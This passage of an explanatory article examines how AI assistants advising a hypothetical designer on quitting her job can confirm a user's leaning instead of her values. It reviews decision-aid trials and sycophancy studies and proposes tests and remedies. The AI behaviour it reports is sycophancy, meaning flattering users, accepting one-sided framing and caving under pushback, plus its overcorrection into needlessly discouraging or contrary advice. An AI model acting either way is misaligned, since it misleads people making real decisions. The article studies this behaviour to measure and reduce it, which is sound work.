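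Some imbalance may be justified, because predecisional distortion makes the designer more likely to have played down the drawbacks of freelancing. But the assistant can base its questions on what she has left out. She named security and said nothing more about it. If she had already explained how she worked out her minimum income, asking again would only express doubt, and the assistant would do better to ask what she would lose by staying at the museum another five years.

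### What a chatbot doesn't share with a counsellor

A language model can easily produce a reply like the second one, but the designer's assistant mostly lacks the support a counsellor has when challenging a client, such as training and supervision. Miller and Rose report that clinicians' ratings of their own motivational interviewing are unrelated to those of trained coders who listen to their sessions, and that the coders' ratings, not the clinicians', predict how clients do. Counsellors who believe they are only listening may be steering, and a supervisor with a recording can catch this. Developers can review a model's conversations too, but nobody is likely to review the designer's with her interests in mind before she resigns. An assistant's assurance that it has been even-handed is probably no more reliable than a counsellor's.

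Counsellors also usually see a client again. If a challenge goes badly, they can apologise the following week or try a better question, and the client has a reason to come back. The designer, by contrast, can close the chat window, or keep asking for new answers and trying other chatbots until one agrees with her. Stored memories give an assistant some continuity, but many people will ask about a decision like this only once.

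The biggest difference between counsellors and AI developers may be how much they learn about the outcome. Researchers followed the drinkers in Miller's early trials for up to two years and could see which counsellors' clients had done well. Counsellors in ordinary practice lose touch with many clients, so they often don't find out how those clients did. But if the designer runs out of work in March and is still seeing a counsellor, the counsellor will hear about it and can ask the next client who wants to go freelance more about money. The developer of her AI assistant may have only a thumbs-up from the day she decided to resign.

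## Asking about values in ways that do not reproduce the leaning

Counsellors and AI assistants usually ask people an open question about what matters to them when they already favour an option. This makes it easy for the designer to give an answer that supports her wish to leave. An adviser can change both the timing and the form of the question. Experiments with shoppers suggest that asking earlier helps. Trials with patients have compared many forms, but their usual measures of success make it hard to tell whether patients made a better decision or just gave a more consistent account of it.

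### Judging features before meeting the options

Comfort is an *attribute* of a backpack, meaning a feature on which backpacks differ, and its components include the material, straps and padding. In Carlson and Pearo (2004), *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components*, some people considered the options' possible features in this kind of detail before they began choosing. The idea is that someone who has already decided she dislikes canvas will find it harder to start liking it just because she is leaning towards the canvas backpack.

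Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, report that people who had first examined the possible features did not distort later information in favour of the leading option, while the others did. Their research included a choice between two real wines. DeKay also says this preparation eliminated the distortion. Prepared participants spent less time judging features they had seen before, which suggests they were reusing opinions they had already formed.

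Carlson and Bond then ran four experiments of their own to see whether the same preparation would protect students from other influences that shouldn't matter. In the first, 68 students compared a cheap backpack with a comfortable one on pages decorated with pictures of either dollar bills or clouds. Some students had first read that backpacks can be made of canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber, but they weren't told what either backpack was made of.

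| What the researchers varied | Change in choices without preparation | Change in choices with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of money or clouds | 35.6 points | −21.5 points |
| Instructions to keep one holiday booking or cancel the other | 20.1 points | 3.2 points |
| A third hotel, clearly worse than one of the other two | 24.0 points | −7.1 points |
| A third hotel again, but students listed the features themselves | 20.1 points | 2.7 points |

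The backpack result is the least clear. The prepared students moved in the opposite direction from the others, which could be chance, since each group had about 17 students, or a side effect of the preparation.

The last experiment most resembles a conversation with an assistant. Students wrote down, for example, which characteristics of a hotel's location might influence them, and this reduced the effect of the third hotel about as much as a ready-made list did. An assistant could ask the designer the same kind of question about jobs in general, such as what a contract or a working week can be like and which versions she would mind.

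The preparation didn't change the average importance that students gave to location, pool and services in the two hotel experiments. It therefore seems to steady people's opinions of individual features, which would protect the scores in the designer's weighted sum more than the weights. But the averages combine students who chose different hotels, so shifts in importance towards each student's favourite hotel could have cancelled out.

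A bigger difficulty is that the designer has been thinking about leaving for months, whereas these students had no favourite when they started. The best time to ask her has passed, unless somebody recorded her answers earlier. Carlson and Bond describe a 1980 study by Wright and Kriewall, who used survey answers to predict which colleges high school students would apply to a year later. The predictions were better for students who had first thought about a list of college features and made a practice choice.

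The order of a conversation may still matter once a leaning exists. In an experiment with 214 people in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013), participants distorted information more when earlier information stayed in view, apparently because repeating it strengthened their early preference. An assistant that sums up the designer's reasons for leaving and then asks about her values might have the same effect. In another experiment in the paper, with 223 people, leaving out repeated questions about which option was ahead didn't significantly affect the final choice. An assistant can therefore probably ask the designer which way she leans without pushing her further in that direction.

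### Five ways to ask the designer

| Form | What the assistant might ask |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters most to you in this decision?" |
| Rating scale | "From 0 to 10, how important are security, independence and family time?" |
| Trade-off question | "How much income would you give up for one more free day a week?" |
| Conjoint analysis | "Which of these two invented jobs would you prefer?", repeated with other pairs |
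| Multicriteria decision analysis | "How much weight does each value deserve?", followed by a calculated ranking of the options |

An open question lets the designer mention something nobody thought to list, such as making exhibitions under her own name, but it also lets her leave out the pension. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013), a review of methods for patients, warns that people who weigh pros and cons may concentrate on whatever is obvious and easy to put into words. If the designer's answer suited her leaning, the assistant couldn't tell, because it would have nothing to compare the answer with.

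A rating scale at least makes her consider security. But she can give all three values a 9, which doesn't show which one to compromise on, or she can give security a 4 because she wants to leave. Ranking rules out ties, but *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) points out that in long lists people place the top and bottom items more reliably than those in the middle.

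A trade-off question asks for an amount, which the assistant can check against the weights she gave. Suppose that losing 5% of her income costs one point of security, and that a free day each week adds one point of independence. The largest cut she should accept for the free day is then

cut = 5% × (weight on independence ÷ weight on security)

If she has given independence a weight of 0.55 and security 0.25, she should be willing to accept a cut of 11%. If she refuses to give up more than 5%, her answer implies that she weights independence and security equally. With family time at 0.2, any answer below about 8%, including this one, favours staying. The assistant can show her the two answers, much as a counsellor points out a discrepancy, and ask which she trusts more.

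However, the conversion into points is the assistant's estimate. If it counted the free day as only half a point, the same 5% answer would imply that independence matters twice as much as security, and leaving would score higher.

*Conjoint analysis* infers weights from choices among invented options instead of asking for them directly. Suppose the designer sees two jobs with equal family time. One scores 9 for security and 4 for independence, the other scores 6 for both, and she picks the first. She therefore values three points of security more than two points of independence, so the ratio of her independence weight to her security weight is below 1.5. In a second pair, she gives up one point of security for two of independence, so the ratio is above 0.5. The weights of 0.55 for independence and 0.25 for security have a ratio of 2.2, which contradicts her first choice. Leaving scores higher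 than staying only if the ratio is above about 1.67, so her first choice is enough to favour staying on these scores. A real analysis uses more pairs and allows for careless answers.

She would find it harder to tailor these choices to her leaning than a rating, because neither job is called "museum" or "freelance". But she might easily recognise freelancing in a job with irregular pay and no meetings. None of these checks would detect a leaning that consistently shaped her weights, trade-offs and choices between jobs.

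The weighted sum is a simple form of *multicriteria decision analysis*. Its result can surprise her if her leaning has shifted the weights only slightly, but after a larger shift it just restates her leaning as a number. She might also see that staying scores higher and then lower the weight on security just enough to reverse the result. An assistant that kept her original weights could at least point out the change.

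### Trials with patients

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from *patient decision aids*, materials such as booklets or websites that explain the options for a medical choice. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) found 33 articles reporting randomised trials of 43 methods, about half of them with people facing a real decision. The methods were *explicit*, meaning people had to do something to work out what mattered to them, such as fill in a worksheet or talk it over with someone. The comparison groups had no such exercise, though their materials might encourage them to think about their values.

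Across 11 trials, explicit methods reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points. Across 14 trials, they reduced *decisional conflict*, a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a choice, by 0.20 standard deviations. Multicriteria analysis produced the best match between values and choices, but no method was reliably better than the others at reducing decisional conflict.

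The form of the exercise also changed what people said was important. In trials on prostate cancer screening, men who chose between invented options were slightly less likely to call the risk of dying the most important consideration, while men who did a rating and ranking exercise gave that risk more importance. Neither exercise changed whether they intended to be screened. In another trial, with 700 women who had a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, a discussion made the drawbacks of a genetic test seem more important and its benefits less important, but did not change the women's intentions.

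Yılmaz and colleagues compared conjoint analysis with simpler methods in a later trial. They asked 282 Dutch adults with a history of other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. Everyone read about both treatments. Before stating a preference, one group ranked six features of treatment by importance, another compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, and the third did neither.

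Neither ranking nor conjoint analysis reliably reduced decisional conflict or made people feel clearer about their values. Average conflict was 20 out of 100 with no exercise, 21 with ranking and 25 with conjoint analysis, differences that could be due to chance. Conflict was low even without an exercise, so there was little room to reduce it. People less confident with numbers felt less conflict after conjoint analysis than after no exercise, while those more confident with numbers felt more.

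The conjoint group's preferred treatments matched their values more often, with odds of a match about 2.4 times those of the group with no exercise and 1.9 times those of the ranking group. But Yılmaz and colleagues added this measure after collecting the data, and they measured values differently across the groups. For the conjoint group, they used the feature that counted most in the 12 comparisons. For the others, they used the feature that people ranked first, or second if survival came first. Some of the improvement may come from this difference in measurement.

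Conjoint analysis also moved people's preferences by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The article's text describes a move towards radiotherapy, but its averages show a move towards surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have drawn attention to surgery's main benefit, greater certainty that the treatment has worked. If so, the exercise did more than repeat people's first impressions, though the researchers' choice of features may have influenced people's final preferences.

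### When a good match proves little

Researchers call a choice *values-congruent* if it fits the values a person reports. Judging advice by this test is circular if the person's leaning has shaped both the choice and the reported values.

Suppose 100 people are in the designer's position. Their earlier weights all favoured staying, but 40 now want to leave, and everyone does what they want. By their earlier weights, 60% chose congruently. If 30 of the 40 have shifted their weights enough to favour leaving by the time a researcher asks about those weights, the figure rises to 90%, although nobody has chosen differently.

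Random assignment removes part of the problem. If both groups in a trial report their values at the same stage, their leanings should inflate the match in both, so a difference between the groups may still be genuine. But an exercise that makes people commit to an answer, and perhaps shows them which option fits it, gives them another reason to be consistent. If it led four more people in every hundred to adjust their answers, it would produce the improvement that Witteman and colleagues found. The trials don't show that this happened, but a measure of congruence can't rule it out.

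Witteman and colleagues raise a similar doubt about multicriteria analysis. The method tells people which option fits their stated values, and the researchers then check whether people choose it. Its good results may therefore be partly due to the similarity between the exercise and the test.

People can also adjust their choices to match their reports. Carlson and Bond worried that students who stated their weights before choosing a hotel might feel bound by them, so in the next experiment they asked for the weights after the choice. Feeling bound might help the designer if she gave her weights before she had a leaning, but if the weights already reflect her leaning, it would only make it harder for her to reconsider.

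Lower decisional conflict is just as ambiguous. Witteman and colleagues include experiments in which adults imagined choosing between two operations for colon cancer. Listing pros and cons and using rating scales each reduced decisional conflict, but neither made the adults' choices fit their values better. An assistant could probably reduce the designer's conflict by telling her that she obviously knows what she wants.

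### Designs that separate the two

The most direct solution is to measure values before a leaning can form. Simon and colleagues did this by having students rate job features before they received the offers. In the hiring experiment, evaluators who fixed their criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not favour the man, though the larger replication found no such bias to remove. Decision aids usually ask about values after giving information about the options, as did 85% of the 61 methods that Fagerlin and colleagues reviewed.

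There is a good reason for that order, because patients can't sensibly weigh a side effect they have never heard of. A researcher who asks early may get values that are free of any leaning but poorly informed. The preparation that Carlson and Pearo studied offers a way to avoid this problem. A decision aid could describe what a month of severe fatigue is like, or a small chance that the cancer returns, and ask how much each would matter before revealing which treatment carries which risk. For the designer, the equivalent would be to describe a winter without work and a week full of meetings before mentioning either job.

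Another design deliberately gives people a leaning. Miller and colleagues randomly varied which option the first piece of information favoured, and almost everyone who read it correctly then put that option ahead. A researcher could do this with two treatments or jobs and then ask people for their weights. Because the groups should have the same underlying values on average, the researcher could attribute a difference in their reported weights to the information order and the leaning it created, without knowing anyone's true weights.

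The trial of conjoint analysis offers a rough test of whether timing matters. The group with no exercise ranked its values after stating a preference, while the ranking group did so beforehand. If stating a preference brings people's values into line with it, the first group should have shown the closer match, but the two groups didn't reliably differ. This is only weak evidence against the circularity, because both groups had already read about the treatments and could have formed a leaning before being asked about their values. The ranking exercise might also have helped some people choose better, which would hide the effect.

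Researchers can also measure outcomes that don't depend on consistency. In a trial with 894 women with heavy periods, a discussion of values reduced the use of more invasive treatment, while information alone didn't affect which treatments women chose. Confirming the women's leanings would probably have had little effect on treatment, so the discussion seems to have done more than that. The changed choices weren't necessarily better, though. Regret is closer to what the designer cares about. One trial found that a values exercise reduced regret, but the effect appeared only a year after people had acted on their decision. At least two other trials found no effect on regret.

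None of the trials described here had a chatbot ask the questions, and those in the 2021 review predate ChatGPT. An assistant that talks with the designer about what matters to her would be using what Witteman and colleagues call open discussion, which did not produce strong results in their review. They suspect that unhurried, high-quality conversations are difficult to achieve. An assistant has the time for one. It could also produce a dozen pairs of invented jobs in seconds, but it would have to decide what each job offers. If it made every independent job well paid, it would learn almost nothing from her choices about how much security she would give up.

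## Testing and training assistants to keep values and leaning apart

An assistant can still use the designer's answers about her values to work out what she hopes to hear, even if it asks about them well. In an essay on telling flatterers from friends, Plutarch, a Greek writer born in the first century, described human advisers who did this. He thought flatterers were hard to detect because friendship begins with shared tastes, and a flatterer copies the tastes of the person he is flattering. He might claim to love hunting to please a hunter, or grow a beard and talk endlessly about Plato's numbers to please a studious young man.

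Plutarch advised testing a flatterer by pretending to change your mind. If you say you want to give up public life for peace and quiet, the flatterer replies that you both should have escaped the turmoil long ago. If you then seem keen on public life again, he tells you that ease is pleasant but inglorious.

The designer could try this by opening a new chat, with stored memories switched off, and writing as though she hoped to stay at the museum. But Plutarch's trick can change a person's leaning and values at the same time. A man who announces that he wants a quiet life may only have a new leaning, or he may have come to care more about peace, which a good adviser should take into account. A fair test has to change them separately.

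### Reversing the leaning, then the values

A researcher could write messages from three women, all designers in identical circumstances. The first gives independence a weight of 0.55 and security 0.25, and hopes to leave. The second has the same weights but hopes to stay. The third hopes to leave but gives security 0.55 and independence 0.25. On the scores used earlier, leaving scores half a point higher than staying for the first two women, and staying scores 2.5 points higher than leaving for the third.

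| What the assistant follows | Independence first, hopes to leave | Independence first, hopes to stay | Security first, hopes to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Her leaning | Leave | Stay | Leave |
| Both | Leave | Stay | Stay |
| Neither | Leave | Leave | Leave |

All four assistants give the first woman the same advice, so they can't be told apart from her conversation alone. Only the assistant that follows only her values meets the earlier definition of respecting them without confirming her leaning. The one that follows both could be the earlier assistant that adds 0.6 points to whichever option a woman favours. That is enough to overturn a lead of 0.5 points but not one of 2.5.

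An assistant that follows neither the user's values nor their leaning might tell everyone to take risks, tell everyone to stay, or never give a verdict. A test that reverses only the leaning would make any of these assistants look perfect, because their answers would not change.

To measure how strongly a leaning affects the advice, the researcher could raise the weight on security in small steps and record where the advice switches from leaving to staying:

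gap = switching weight when she hopes to leave − switching weight when she hopes to stay

An assistant that follows only her values switches at 0.30 in both cases, so its gap is zero. An assistant that adds 0.6 to the option she favours switches at 0.36 when she hopes to leave and at 0.24 when she hopes to stay, so its gap is 0.12. An assistant biased toward freelancing by the same 0.6 switches at 0.36 in both cases, so its gap is also zero, even though it switches later than it should. An assistant that ignores her values never switches.

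The researcher can calculate the gap without knowing the right advice, but would need to run each message many times because replies vary by chance. The calculation also uses the user's stated weights as given, so it can't show whether her leaning has already shaped them.

### Both sides of a quarrel

The closest existing test tells the story of a moral conflict from each side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was not in the wrong. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, then asked 11 models to label the narrator of each version as either in the wrong or not.

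On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama 3 8B. When the models wrote full replies, they accepted both people's framing in 76% of pairs. GPT-5 cleared both people in only 22% of pairs but accepted both framings in 81%, so a model can give fairly consistent verdicts and still accept each person's framing.

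In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short project from January 2026, Wang found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details in the rewriting. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points. A test based on the designer's case could go wrong in the same way. Her mention of a happy ex-colleague hints at her leaning but is also evidence about freelancing, so a researcher who cut it from the version in which she hopes to stay would also be changing the facts.

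ELEPHANT covers only part of the two-way test. It doesn't supply the people's values or reverse them, so a model that ignored values could get a perfect score. A model that blamed everybody could also get one, because the score counts only pairs in which the model clears both people.

As one remedy, Cheng and colleagues trained separate versions of a model to favour honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust. The version trained on responsibility cleared both people in only 23% of pairs. Applying one value to both sides of a quarrel makes sense, but an assistant trained this way might tell every designer to keep her pension, whatever she said mattered to her.

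### Rewriting the user's message

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the form of a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some plainly stated the claim or its opposite, and others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 versions, and two models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and three other signs of sycophancy.

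Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. This gap is a difference in scores, not in the share of replies that were sycophantic. Most scores were low, with a median of 1 out of 15.

Professed certainty also affected the score. By the study's estimates, the odds of a higher score were about 2.4 times as great for "I believe" as for a plain statement. Going from "I believe" to "I am convinced" raised the odds by only about another 10%.

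Dubois and colleagues then had models turn statements into questions before answering. In the one-step version, a model rewrote the message and answered it. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the message and passed only the question to another. They compared both versions with an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic".

| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
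|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | 0.19 |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, suggests that developers add such an instruction and that users ask questions instead of stating beliefs. The designer already does this when she asks whether she should resign, but her leaning still shows in her complaint about meetings and her remark about fear.

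Rewriting could also remove the values an adviser needs. The one-step version's instruction asks for a question without pronouns, so "I care most about independence, and I believe I should resign" might become "Is resigning the right choice?" A second model that saw only that question would have to give every designer the same general answer, ignoring both her leaning and her values. In the one-step version, the model can still see the original message, so it has her values but also her leaning.

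The experiment couldn't detect such a loss because its statements were general opinions that didn't include anyone's priorities. Dubois and colleagues do warn that automatic rewriting could subtly alter what a user means. A better rewrite for the designer would remove the option she favours, keep her facts, values and weights, and ask which job fits them, but the experiment did not test that version.

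### Anthropic's guidance conversations

In April 2026, Anthropic published how often it had found Claude to be sycophantic when people asked for personal guidance. The company took a random sample of a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy include telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

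Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the sample but accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, more than any other topic. Careers made up 26% of the sample but accounted for fewer sycophantic conversations than relationships did, so their rate can't have been much above 12%.

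The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be empathetic and gets only one side of the story. The grading may explain some of the difference, since abandoning a position under challenge counts as sycophancy and can only happen when a user pushes back.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios for training, based on the patterns it had found, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as though the new models had written the earlier replies themselves. Users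 had shared these conversations as feedback.

In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved across the other topics too. But Anthropic says it can't determine how much the training scenarios contributed, because many other things had changed between the models and it had no comparison version trained without the scenarios. The test may also have favoured the newer model, because it used conversations in which older models had already failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and Anthropic checked only a small subset by hand.

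A grader that rewards holding firm could also penalise a justified change of mind. If the designer objects that she has two years' savings, or explains for the first time how little a steady income matters to her, the assistant should reconsider. One of Anthropic's examples suggests that a model can take such details into account without simply giving in. When a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer under pushback, while Opus 4.7 explained that the messages weren't clingy, though the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

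The evidence on later models is less specific. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but neither statement can be compared with the April figures for personal guidance. In Parikh's tests, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still agreed at least as often as usual once users said they had settled on an option. Guyot reported in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (30 November 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their assistants can inflame personal conflicts with overly categorical advice.

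### Rewarding two kinds of response

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used artificial examples to train models to give less weight to the user's opinion, so that they repeated a user's answer less often, even on questions with no correct answer. A model that applied this lesson too broadly might ignore the designer's values along with her leaning. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues more generally that such training should preserve a model's ability to update.

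Developers can reward the two abilities separately. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models with a five-part reward that included resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the context and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell on all their measures, and it also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test that used a form of pressure not found in the training. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes SycoBench-600, a benchmark that similarly scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from willingness to accept genuine corrections.

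A developer could do the same for advice by generating thousands of message sets like the three from the designers. The assistant would earn one reward for giving the same advice when only the leaning changed, and another for changing its advice when the weights on the user's values changed enough. With only the first reward, it could succeed by telling everyone to stay. Mohsin and colleagues also rewarded suppressing agreement, which might suit advice less well, because the assistant would be right to agree with the woman who puts independence first and hopes to leave.

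### Remedies within a conversation

An assistant could also try to keep values and leaning apart while it is giving advice, without further training.

| Remedy | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Name the value that counts against the favoured option | Only a broader instruction to give two opposite perspectives |
| Say which weight would reverse the advice | No, though researchers have tested a related kind of private reasoning |
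| Have a second model advise without seeing the leaning | Only on general opinions, without anyone's values |

An assistant could name the opposing value in one sentence, such as "Security counts against leaving." For a colleague who hoped to stay, it would name independence. Cheng and colleagues tested a broader instruction, which told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives. On general advice questions, GPT-4o without the instruction accepted the user's framing 34 percentage points more often than human advisers did. With the instruction, it accepted the framing 9 points less often than they did. On posts where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, GPT-4o still accepted the framing more often than humans did, but the gap fell from 34 points to 16. Cheng and colleagues caution that people may not want two opposing views on a sensitive subject.

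The assistant could show the designer how close the decision is by saying which weight would reverse its advice. It might say, "Leaving comes out slightly ahead if security gets 25% of the weight. Above 30%, I'd advise you to stay." She might then realise that her wish to leave could easily have shifted her weights by that much. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives a similar reason for non-specialists to ask experts what would change their numbers and under what conditions a claim holds.

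However, if an assistant scored freelancing 6 for security instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 30% to 43%, and the designer would think the case for leaving was much safer than it is. The assistant should therefore explain its scores as well.

*SWAY* (2026) tested having models reason privately about how they would respond under the opposite assumption. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most of the models, including some that a direct instruction had not helped or had made worse. The designer's assistant could work out what it would tell a woman with the same values who hoped to stay, and check whether its reply changes. It would then be running the leaning half of the two-way test on itself.

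The third remedy would be to give a second model only a summary of her facts, values and weights. The second model couldn't favour her leaning if the summary didn't reveal it, but a line such as "She doesn't want fear to decide" would be a strong hint. To test for such hints, a researcher could have the first model summarise pairs of people with identical values and opposite leanings, then have another model guess which person in each pair hopes to leave. If the guesses were right clearly more than half the time, the summaries would be revealing the leaning.

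Since the leaning may point to a value the designer hasn't named, the first model should ask about that before it writes the summary.

### When an assistant disagrees too readily

An assistant trained not to flatter users could start opposing them instead. If it told everyone who hoped to leave to stay, and everyone who hoped to stay to leave, its advice would depend on their leanings just as much as a flatterer's. It would tell the three designers "stay", "leave" and "stay". A milder version might take 0.6 points off whichever option the user favours. Its switching weights would be 0.24 when the user hopes to leave and 0.36 when the user hopes to stay, a gap of −0.12.

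Many sycophancy scores can't fall below zero, so they don't detect when a model leans against the user. *SWAY* uses a score that can be negative. Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against the user, and its score fell from −0.081 to −0.374 when it reasoned about the opposite assumption. Cheng and colleagues found that telling models to be less validating removed validation even where it was appropriate. When they added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply the instruction to every prompt or to none.

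Parikh found that 35 of 106 models agreed significantly less often when a user ended with "right?" than when the question was neutral, while eight agreed significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 42 points less often, although "right?" adds no information about the options. The models weren't cautious in general, since 103 of the 106 agreed more often with a hesitant "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. Someone who writes to an assistant about resigning may well sound more hesitant than confident.

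The results also depended on the wording of the neutral question. The average effect of "right?" was −7 points when the question named one option, −1 when it named both, and −17 when the user asked "Should I go with" an option. The switching gap avoids this problem because it compares two opposite leanings and needs no neutral question.

Developers have begun to track excessive discouragement. The Anthropic assessment that found Sonnet 5 less sycophantic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing in tone. Some users have also complained about newer models. The journalist Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining*, wrote that Claude had become harder to work with and more often misread what he was asking for. This is one person's experience, and misreading a request is a different fault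 from opposing a user's leaning.

A critical tone is poor evidence that an assistant's advice is independent of the user's leaning. Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* warns of flatterers whose frankness "winks while it frowns", such as Himerius, who scolded one of the stingiest misers in Athens for being careless with money. An assistant could flatter the designer in the same way by telling her sternly that she has been far too loyal to the museum and too modest about her talent. A grader looking for frankness might approve, even though the assistant is urging her to do what she already wanted. A researcher could detect this by reversing her leaning and checking whether the assistant then scolds her for being restless.
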